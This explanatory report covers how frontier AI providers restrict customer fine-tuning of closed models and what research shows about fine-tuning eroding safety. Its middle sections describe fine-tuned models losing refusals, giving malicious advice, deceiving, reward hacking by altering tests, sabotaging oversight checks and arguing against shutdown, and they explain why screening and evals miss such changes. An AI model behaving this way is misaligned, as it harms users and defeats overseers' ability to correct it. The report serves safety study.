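# Tiered and restricted access to fine-tuning of frontier closed models

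## What is fine-tuning of a closed model, and how can it be limited?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. It changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model on their own machines. A closed model is one whose weights stay on the servers of its developer or a cloud company working with it. Outsiders can use such a model only through a service, and can fine-tune it only if the company runs the training for them.

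OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all sold fine-tuning of closed models, and Amazon has offered it for one of Anthropic's Claude models. From 2023 to 2026, the companies limited the service by model, training method, customer and sales channel, and they often left out their most capable ("frontier") models.

### What the customer does and what it gets

An insurer might want to sort incoming claims into three groups: pay, ask for more documents, or refer to the fraud team. It would collect old claims that its staff sorted correctly and put them in a text file, one example per line. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and suggests starting with 50, according to its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for best results.

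The firm uploads the file, picks a training method and a base model (the provider's finished model, which the training will customise), and launches the job. Minutes or hours later, it receives a name for the customised model. At OpenAI, this name starts with "ft:" followed by the base model's name, and the customer can add its own label. The firm then uses this name in its requests in place of the standard model's name.

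The new weights stay on the provider's servers, and the firm uses the name to call them without ever holding them. Google's equivalent of the name is an endpoint, an address on its cloud where the customer sends requests. Because training and use both happen on the provider's machines, the provider can inspect the training file, test the tuned model, refuse to run it, or switch it off later.

The customer pays to train the model and again to use it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has quoted training prices starting at $1.70 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also charges an hourly hosting fee for each customised model in service, even if nobody uses it, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. Microsoft takes a model out of service after 15 idle days, but the customer can put it back.

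Microsoft says it uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer numbers than the model contains. In its standard form, LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added as a correction, so the customised model runs on *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 131,000, less than 1% of that. Google lets customers choose an "adapter size", which sets the number of trainable parameters in a similar way. A larger adapter can learn harder tasks but needs more data and time. A customer's fine-tuned model may therefore be a small set of corrections that doesn't work without the base model.

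### Prompting and retrieval leave the weights alone

The insurer has two simpler options. The first is prompting, which means including instructions and a few sample claims in every request. The second is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the insurer's documents at the time of each request and adds the relevant passages, such as the policy wording, to the prompt. Microsoft illustrates this with a staff assistant that answers questions like whether a health plan covers eyeglasses.

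Prompting and retrieval don't change the model's weights. A good prompt does change what the model writes, though it has to be sent again with every request, so Microsoft (2026) goes too far in claiming that prompting and retrieval "do not change model behavior".

Fine-tuning moves that cost up front. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists mostly practical advantages. A training file can hold more examples than a single request can. Prompts get shorter, so each claim costs less to process, and a small, cheap model may do well enough on one narrow task to replace a large one. OpenAI also concedes that prompting may be all a customer needs. Retrieval is better for policy wording that changes every few months, because the firm can swap a document without training anything. The firm can also combine retrieval with prompting and fine-tuning.

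### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give. One line of the insurer's file might pair a claim for a hail-dented bonnet, including photographs and a repair invoice, with the correct answer, "pay". Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give that answer to that claim and, if the examples are representative, to similar claims it has not seen. Too many passes through the file can lead the model to memorise the examples rather than learn to handle new claims, so OpenAI keeps copies of the model from the last three passes and the customer can return to an earlier one. Microsoft tells most customers to start with SFT.

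Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The insurer might want the model to give a reason for the pile it chooses. For a claim with no invoice, both answers give the right pile, but the preferred one names the missing invoice while the other says only that the file is incomplete. Training on such pairs teaches the model which wording the firm prefers. OpenAI and Microsoft sell a form of this called direct preference optimization (DPO). OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes a setting named beta, between 0 and 2, that controls how closely the new model keeps to its previous behaviour, with higher values keeping it closer. OpenAI recommends a round of SFT on the preferred answers first.

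Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) gives the model no answers to copy. The model produces its own, and training pushes it towards those that a scoring rule, the grader, rates highly. OpenAI restricts the method to reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. For each claim the service draws several answers, scores them, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The insurer writes the grader. If it follows the worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, half the score goes to the label and half to the explanation:

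score = 0.5 × pile + 0.5 × reason

Here "pile" is 1 if the answer matches the adjuster's decision and 0 otherwise, and "reason" is a score between 0 and 1 given by a second model. If the reason scores 0.5, the answer earns 0.75 in total with the right pile and 0.25 with the wrong one.

This insurer would have trouble meeting two of OpenAI's conditions. If the base model never gets a certain kind of claim right, there are no good answers to reinforce. And with only three classes, a random guess is right about a third of the time, so training often rewards bad reasoning. OpenAI advises splitting the classes into finer ones or asking for open-ended answers.

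### Five kinds of limit

A provider can restrict fine-tuning by base model, training method, customer, sales channel and time. Each limit applies separately, so a customer who meets four of them can still be blocked by the fifth.

The first limit is usually on which base models customers can fine-tune. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 for new prompt-based work, but the newest models it listed for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were the GPT-4.1 family, from April 2025. The insurer could send its claims to GPT-5.6 but could fine-tune only the older models.

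The choice of method depends on the base model. The table shows the OpenAI models that Microsoft listed for fine-tuning in mid-2026. The terms for GPT-5 come from Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*.

| Base model | SFT | DPO | RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4o | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | yes | yes | no |
| o4-mini (a reasoning model) | no | no | yes |
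| GPT-5 (a reasoning model) | no | no | by invitation |

An insurer with a file of sorted claims and no grader could use the options in the first three rows. To fine-tune a reasoning model, it would have to write a grader, and for GPT-5 it would also need an invitation.

Providers can limit which customers may fine-tune a model. A self-serve product is open to any paying customer who meets published conditions, without case-by-case approval. An allowlist is more restrictive, because only customers the provider has approved may use the feature. Access can also depend on past use. From 7 May 2026, OpenAI accepted no training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned before, and from 2 July it also turned away those that had fine-tuned before but had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.

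The fine-tuning options for a model can depend on which company sells access to it. OpenAI's own list in August 2026 gave only GPT-4o for training on images, such as photographs of damage submitted with insurance claims, whereas Microsoft also listed GPT-4.1 for images and text. The options also vary by region. Microsoft offered training of GPT-4.1 in Sweden with a guarantee that the data would stay in the region. The only Anthropic model in the July 2026 list in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, and it was available for training in only one region of the western United States. An insurer that had to keep its claims data in Europe could therefore train GPT-4.1 through Microsoft but not Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock.

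Time limits can apply to new training or to the use of a finished model. In early 2026 Microsoft gave firms until 31 March to become fine-tuning customers for GPT-4o, and those that did could continue to train it afterwards. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs, even from active customers, on 6 January 2027, but models they have already trained will keep running for as long as their base models do.

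### "Generally available" to whom?

Providers label their products by release stage, and these labels are easy to misread as statements about access. General availability (GA) means the provider regards a product as finished and supports it. A preview is an unfinished product, which may be open to every customer or only to approved ones. Microsoft lists reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as GA, but a footnote limits it to invited customers. Microsoft had labelled the same offer a private preview a month earlier, and the change to GA did not open it to customers without an invitation.

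The labels for old models can be misleading in the same way. Once a model is "deprecated" on Azure, Microsoft lets existing customers keep deploying it but not new ones. Microsoft decides who is an existing customer separately for each Azure subscription, so a new department of the same insurer counts as a new customer if it has its own subscription.

### Why a fine-tuned model ends with its base model

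OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as their base model, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027. If the insurer trained a new sorter on 5 January, the last day before OpenAI stops taking jobs, it could use the sorter for only nine days. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer with models built on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on them would be wasted. Some of it would not be, because the customer owns the training file and the grader and could use them for another model. The customer can't transfer the trained weights, though, because it never had access to them.

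Part of the reason is technical. A LoRA correction works only with the weights it was trained on, so those weights have to stay in service. The provider decides for how long, and the same base model can have different retirement dates in different places. Under Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, the standard GPT-4.1 retires on 14 October 2026, but customers' fine-tuned versions stay in service until 14 October 2027, and existing customers can train new ones until at least April 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. Otherwise the insurer has to fine-tune a newer base model from scratch, if the provider allows anyone to do so.

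### Where safety comes in

The customer's training changes the same weights as the provider's safety training, which taught the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. A training file that teaches the model to sort claims can therefore also weaken those refusals, whether or not the customer intends it.

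## What does customer fine-tuning do to safety behaviour, and can providers check for it?

Researchers began testing how fine-tuning affects the safety of closed models soon after OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. They have found that training on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and that training on bad answers can make it give malicious answers on subjects the data didn't cover. The closed models in these experiments are all OpenAI's, so the results are not direct evidence about Gemini or Claude.

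### Harmless data and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service. Much of the paper concerns deliberate attacks, but they also imitated a customer with no bad intentions by training the model for one pass through each of Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions paired with helpful answers.

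They then gave the model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got the worst score. The model received the same system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) before and after training, so the prompt can't explain any difference in the rate. They ran the same test on Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model with public weights.

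| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about 105 harmful answers out of 330, up from about 18. In both models, safety worsened more consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories.

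It's less clear what this means for the insurer with its sorted claims, because Qi and colleagues didn't test any dataset like that. Alpaca and Dolly train a model to answer whatever it is asked, which is close to the opposite of refusing. A file in which every answer is "pay" or "refer to the fraud team" trains it to do something much narrower.

The training settings also mattered. In further runs with Alpaca, a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safety behaviour more, but extra passes through the data did not necessarily weaken it further. At the time, OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of passes.

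The same team also tried to lower the harmfulness rate by mixing examples of harmful requests and proper refusals into the Alpaca file before training GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 such examples and to 19.7% with 500, but it was 22.1% with 1,000. Adding more than 250 examples therefore made little further difference, and the rate stayed well above the model's original 5.5%.

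### Bad answers and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training produces broadly harmful behaviour absent from the training data.

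Betley's team also trained a control model on secure code, but only the model trained on insecure code became misaligned, according to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Fine-tuning on code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. The size of the effect is more doubtful. The best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report a rate of 6% on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

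Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and then looked for it outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they produced correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind. They then gave every copy 44 open-ended prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. A stated desire for more power alone did not count.

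Training on wrong answers in any of the eight fields made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers in the same fields did not. This is a good comparison because the two groups of models differ in little except whether their training answers were right. A copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones.

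Reinforcement training can also cause general misalignment. Wang's team trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and found significant misalignment in many of the fields they tried. A single score carries far less information than a written example, so the team concluded that general misalignment must be easy to produce through training. A customer's faulty grader could therefore damage the model's behaviour outside the task it was written for.

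With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. For code, the threshold was 75%. Wang's team also tested mistakes that people had really made: vulnerable functions from public code, poor solutions to maths problems, and faulty questions and answers on other topics. These made GPT-4o misaligned only to the extent that they also made it incoherent. Once the team excluded incoherent versions, every human-written dataset gave less than 1% misaligned answers. On this evidence, a few wrongly decided claims in the insurer's file are unlikely to make its model malicious.

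### How well the effect replicates

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, with a copy fine-tuned on secure code for comparison. The insecure-code copy did worse on all six tests. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, and misalignment rose by 13.4 points on a test they designed, in which the model completes 240 unfinished sentences.

They had less success with the 12 open models they trained, which ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model twice, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. The two that did so both times were the only instruction-trained models in the set with more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size overall (a correlation of 0.67). The low count across the 12 should therefore give little reassurance to a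 company whose best models are probably very large.

*Alignment Pretraining (2026)* reports a different result. All four of its models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets (bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports), even the models whose earlier training was designed to make them better aligned. The training data probably explains much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein used insecure code, which Wang's team had already found less damaging than wrong advice. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, insecure code caused no misalignment and medical data caused about 42%.

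Schreiber and Goldstein think a careful customer can avoid the effect. They saved copies of their open models throughout training and found that the models learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. An OpenAI customer can't stop that precisely, because OpenAI saves copies only at the end of each pass through the data, and this training lasted only one pass. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task.

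That leaves about a quarter of the effect in place. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also had less success with training settings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned overall while fitting the training data equally well. For closed models, Schreiber and Goldstein seem too confident in calling the problem an avoidable artefact of training.

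Reversing the damage looked even easier. Wang's team took the copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, though, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal even after more training.

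Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to distrust quick recoveries. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore safe behaviour and even to protect the model from the next round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time. This doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, since they tested only one much smaller model, but it does mean that a small amount of safe data can't be relied on to make a model safe again.

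### Why training on one thing changes another

One proposed mechanism is that the customer's training overwrites the refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, the service looks for the change in weights, Δθ, that minimises

Σ −log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the provider's weights, and each example *i* in the customer's file has a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and a target answer *a*. The sum gets smaller as the target answers become more likely. It has no term for harmful requests that the model should refuse, so training can weaken refusals without increasing the sum. Qi and colleagues suggest this kind of forgetting as one cause of their results. They also suggest a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, in which training on helpful examples would favour helpfulness.

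Their results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on harmless data reduced refusals, larger weight changes generally reduced them more, and mixing refusals back into the data (which adds the missing terms to the sum) restored some of them. Rao and colleagues report that later work by Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If so, a training file that teaches a model to start answering immediately may undo the main effect of safety training. All of this evidence is indirect, since it comes from observing what the models write.

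The other mechanism involves the characters a model learns from its original training text, which includes writing by many sorts of people, some of them cynical or malicious. Fine-tuning on a customer's file full of bad advice can make such advice more likely by strengthening a character who would give it, and that character would behave badly in other ways too. Wang and colleagues proposed this account and tested it by examining the internals of GPT-4o.

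The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many "features", each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable theme. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see how its answers changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others related to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the copies trained on bad data suppressed their misalignment.

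The team changed the feature directly and the behaviour changed as a result, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. The experiment needed access to GPT-4o's internal activity, which customers don't have.

Two further findings support the persona account. After o3-mini was rewarded for bad answers, its written reasoning (chain of thought) sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Wang's team also repeated the supervised experiments on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version. A loss of refusals can't explain this result, because the helpful-only model rarely refused to begin with. With reinforcement training, however, the safety-trained o3-mini became less misaligned than its helpful-only version, so refusal training may offer some protection in that case.

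Later work suggests that the two mechanisms may overlap. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features (2026)*, bad training data strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and requests to bypass restrictions, as the persona account predicts, but it also weakened features for refusal and for the model's identity as an assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that training shifted a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, which also suggests a general change of disposition. But the misalignment varied a good deal from question to question, so a single switch from good to bad doesn't fully describe the change.

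Still, a model with emergent misalignment may keep refusing direct requests for harmful help, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment (2026)* points out. Rao's team saw the same thing when they gave their misaligned Qwen a standard set of harmful requests and got no strong signal. The misalignment appeared in its answers to innocent questions. A provider that tests only for refusals could pass a model like this.

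Limiting the size of the customisation wouldn't prevent emergent misalignment either. Turner and colleagues (2025), in a study that Wang's team describe, produced it in open models with a rank-1 LoRA correction to a single weight matrix. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in the earlier example, this correction has only 8,192 trainable numbers.

### Correction and shutdown

Nearly all these figures measure refusals or answers to open questions. Safety behaviour also includes accepting correction, which a few of the experiments come close to measuring.

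Wang's team trained one copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated, for instance by altering or skipping tests (known as reward hacking), and another on honest attempts. Both copies scored 0% on the 44 open prompts usually used to test for emergent misalignment. But in scenarios where removing a safety check would help with some other goal, such as making the software around the model run faster, the copy trained on cheating sabotaged oversight more often. It was also more likely to answer confidently when the question needed a tool it didn't have. So a customer could make a model more likely to sabotage oversight by fine-tuning it on answers that cheat on unit tests, and the usual test for emergent misalignment would not detect the change.

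Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence-completion test has eight categories of 30 sentences each, including "Authority and Obedience" and "Self-Preservation and Goals". Their GPT-4o result covers what the model wrote about these subjects, which may differ from how it would act. Neither experiment shows whether a customised model would let its operator stop it partway through a job.

Providers can use existing tests to check how a fine-tuned model responds to being shut down. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* gives a scoring rule for conversations in which a user is considering switching off an AI system. A model fails if it argues against the shutdown with reasonable-sounding objections, such as the money already spent or the risks of changing over. *ShutdownMod (2026)* takes recordings of AI agents at work and inserts a shutdown request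 at different points, so the tester doesn't need to invent a new task each time. Its survey of earlier shutdown tests covers frontier models in general, but the method needs a model that can continue a recorded task, and a provider has one as soon as a customer's fine-tuning job finishes.

A single misalignment score can also mislead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike (2026)* found fine-tuned models that had the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions but different mixtures of bad behaviour. The paper measures eight behaviours separately. It also compares each model with one trained on matched harmless data, to avoid mistaking a loss of ability for misalignment.

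### Screening the training file

OpenAI and Microsoft both check customers' fine-tuning jobs before and after training. Being admitted to the service doesn't exempt a customer from either check.

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, an automatic system first searches the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job, and the customer can edit the file and try again. The only models named on the page are GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

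The filter doesn't account for why a customer needs unpleasant examples. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because of violent content, which her organisation needed to build a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on models in use, but the approval didn't apply to training. This fits Microsoft's documentation, which says that customers can't change the thresholds for fine-tuning, either directly or through their own filter settings. An insurer fine-tuning a model on claims for serious injuries might have the same problem.

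OpenAI has screened training files since it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers for fine-tuning, according to release notes cited by Qi and colleagues. A customer whose file fails may learn very little about why. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer complained that jobs on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini had stopped with an "unsafe training file" error, although GPT-3.5 accepted the same data. The developer had run the file through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very sensitive setting and found nothing. This is one customer's account and the data isn't public, but it shows how hard it can be to contest a rejection without knowing which lines caused it.

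Screening can detect only problems that are visible in the training file. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of helpful answers and contain nothing that a filter for violence or hate is meant to catch, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped refusing many harmful requests after being fine-tuned on them. Such a filter isn't meant to catch wrong advice about car maintenance either. Researchers have also shown that screening misses some files designed to do harm. A provider therefore has to test the finished model too, as Qi and colleagues recommended in 2023.

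### Testing the finished model

OpenAI now tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm, help with illicit acts, propaganda and sensitive data. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model from use if it misses any of them. The customer can see which categories the model failed, and OpenAI expects them to improve the data and train again. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own tests, since its tests may not cover their use.

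In one customer's log, posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, OpenAI's service checked the format of the files in seven seconds, trained GPT-4.1 mini for about 47 minutes and created the new model before starting the safety test. The test failed with an internal error on three attempts, and the whole job failed even though the training had worked. The name "refusals_v3" suggests that OpenAI tests refusals specifically and has revised the test more than once.

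Revisions to a provider's safety tests can change whether a fine-tuned model passes. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer whose model had passed trained again with the same data, seed and settings, and the new model failed. The training data was harmless, consisting of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from recurring and advised waiting a day or two before retrying. The reply reads like an admission that the test was at fault.

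Microsoft tests the finished model by simulating a conversation with it, using the same four categories as its data screening. If the model produces harmful content above an acceptable rate, the customer can't deploy it and doesn't pay for the training. Microsoft keeps only the result of whether the model can be deployed. Microsoft says its general safety-testing tool uses one GPT-4o model to produce hostile prompts and another to label the answers, which gives some idea of how such a conversation can work. If a customer pauses a job, Microsoft makes the partly trained model available only after safety evaluations are complete.

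A provider should easily detect the damage that Qi's team found. With 330 questions, the sampling error on a harmfulness rate of 31.8% is under 3 percentage points, too small for anyone to confuse that rate with 5.5%. Whether the provider would then block the model depends on the pass mark, and OpenAI's guide gives no figures. Rare behaviour is much harder to catch. If a model does something dangerous in one answer out of 1,000, a test with 330 answers will miss it about 72% of the time.

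The choice of categories is a bigger limitation. Emergent misalignment would show up in some of them. For example, a model that recommends bank robbery ought to fail on illicit acts, provided the test includes innocent questions about money. But neither company lists deception, sabotage of oversight or resistance to shutdown. Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o worsened most on deception, and they could evidently question it after training. Wang's cheating copy scored 0% for misalignment even on prompts designed to reveal it, so it would very probably have passed a test for hateful or violent content.

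Wang and colleagues suggested looking inside the model as well. The toxic-persona feature was clearly more active once 5% of the training data was bad, even though the 44 prompts still showed no misalignment at that point. It was also more active in the copy that had learned to cheat. A provider could measure this feature after every job as an early warning. The test OpenAI describes to customers measures only the model's behaviour.

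## How did OpenAI open fine-tuning of GPT-4-class models in stages?

OpenAI let developers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo from August 2023, but it offered GPT-4 fine-tuning only to approved applicants, starting that November. In August 2024, GPT-4o became the first full-size GPT-4-class model that any paying customer could fine-tune. OpenAI made GPT-4.1 available for fine-tuning on the day it released the model in April 2025. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcements and, for 2024 and 2025, mostly from its *Changelog* for developers.

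| Model | Released to developers | Fine-tuning offered | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | August 2023 | developers, self-serve |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | November 2023 | approved applicants |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 20 August 2024 | all paying customers, after a restricted trial |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | customers in the top two usage tiers |
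| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | 14 April 2025 | no limit stated |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | 7 May 2025 | all paying customers |

### GPT-3.5 Turbo first

In July 2023, OpenAI gave all its paying developers access to GPT-4. It said it was working on "safely enabling" fine-tuning for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and expected to offer it by the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* promised priority to customers who had fine-tuned older models, because OpenAI was going to shut those models down in January 2024 and the customers would have to train replacements.

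OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August and screened the training files. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* lists a training price of $8 per million tokens, counted once for each pass through the data, so three passes through a 100,000-token file cost $2.40. OpenAI said that in early tests a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo had matched or beaten the standard GPT-4 on certain narrow tasks. If so, many customers had little need to fine-tune GPT-4 itself.

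OpenAI nevertheless promised GPT-4 fine-tuning for "this fall", and OpenAI repeated the promise when it named the company Scale as a partner for businesses that wanted help with fine-tuning. What OpenAI announced on 6 November was narrower, an "experimental access program" that customers had to apply to join. (A separate and much more expensive programme, Custom Models, offered selected organisations a version of GPT-4 trained with OpenAI's own researchers.)

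### Getting into the GPT-4 programme

OpenAI said that developers who were actively using GPT-3.5 fine-tuning would see an option to apply for access in their fine-tuning console. In the announcement, it didn't explain how much use counted as active or how it would choose among applicants.

The rest of what is known comes from anecdotal posts by users on OpenAI's developer forum. Several users saw GPT-4 in the list of base models, but selecting it only brought up a button that led to an access request form. According to text that one user copied from the form, OpenAI wanted details of the intended application and would notify applicants when the product was ready for wider use. In the thread *Fine-tuning API 'gpt-4-0613' not existed*, another user, who had no access and was repeating what others had said, described a stricter form that required applicants to explain why the current models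 didn't work for them.

Past use seems to have mattered a lot. One developer had run 15 to 20 fine-tuning jobs before the option appeared, while another, who had never fine-tuned anything, didn't get it. A user also posted a reply attributed to OpenAI's support staff, saying that only organisations that had actively fine-tuned other models could apply, because fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would be enough for most of them.

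This rule was awkward for anyone whose task was beyond GPT-3.5. One developer wanted to train a model on images and had the money to do it, but had no use for GPT-3.5 and so had never fine-tuned it. Developers who were allowed to apply weren't guaranteed a place either. One user applied twice without success, and another reported applying in early November and hearing nothing.

Those admitted to the programme had to train an older model, gpt-4-0613. OpenAI had released a preview of the newer GPT-4 Turbo on the same day it announced the programme. GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 per million input tokens without fine-tuning, while a fine-tuned GPT-4 cost $45, so training had to improve the results considerably to be worth the money.

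### OpenAI's two reasons

OpenAI explained the limited access by saying that its early tests suggested customers would need "more work to achieve meaningful improvements" with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, where fine-tuning had brought large gains. It said it would invite more developers to apply as "quality and safety for GPT-4 fine-tuning improves". OpenAI didn't claim that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were dangerous, or say how good or safe they would have to become before it widened access. It published no data on quality or safety with the announcement.

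The first reason is plausible, because a better base model leaves less room for improvement. Suppose GPT-3.5 sorts 60% of the insurer's claims correctly and GPT-4 sorts 85%. If fine-tuning brings both to 90%, GPT-3.5 gains 30 percentage points and GPT-4 gains only 5.

One early participant's results roughly matched what OpenAI had said. Supersimple, a data-analysis company, fine-tuned several OpenAI models on tens of millions of tokens of questions and answers to turn users' questions into database queries. The Decoder's *Supersimple fine-tunes GPT-4 and sees diminishing returns in performance leaps* reports that, on the company's internal test of 100 questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4 did much better than the standard GPT-4 and beat GPT-3.5 by 56%. But fine-tuning improved GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 less than the older Davinci. Supersimple was also unhappy with GPT-4's speed and price,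 and used its fine-tuned version only for certain questions and the most critical steps. These results come from one company's test of an unusual task.

In April 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* reported results from fine-tuning GPT-4 for Korean-language customer service with SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company. Compared with the standard GPT-4, conversation summaries improved by 35% and recognition of what the customer wanted by 33%, while satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. OpenAI didn't explain how it measured these results. The project took several weeks and involved OpenAI's technical staff, who used methods that weren't available through the ordinary service. It shows that fine-tuning could improve GPT-4 a lot, but not how much improvement an ordinary customer could expect from uploading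 a file.

OpenAI's announcements from November 2023 to August 2024 give no safety test results for fine-tuned GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Outside researchers Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) reported in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* that fine-tuning could remove core safeguards from GPT-4, even when the training examples were harmless. OpenAI may well have improved its protections over the following months, but it published nothing that would let an outsider check.

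### GPT-4o mini, then GPT-4o

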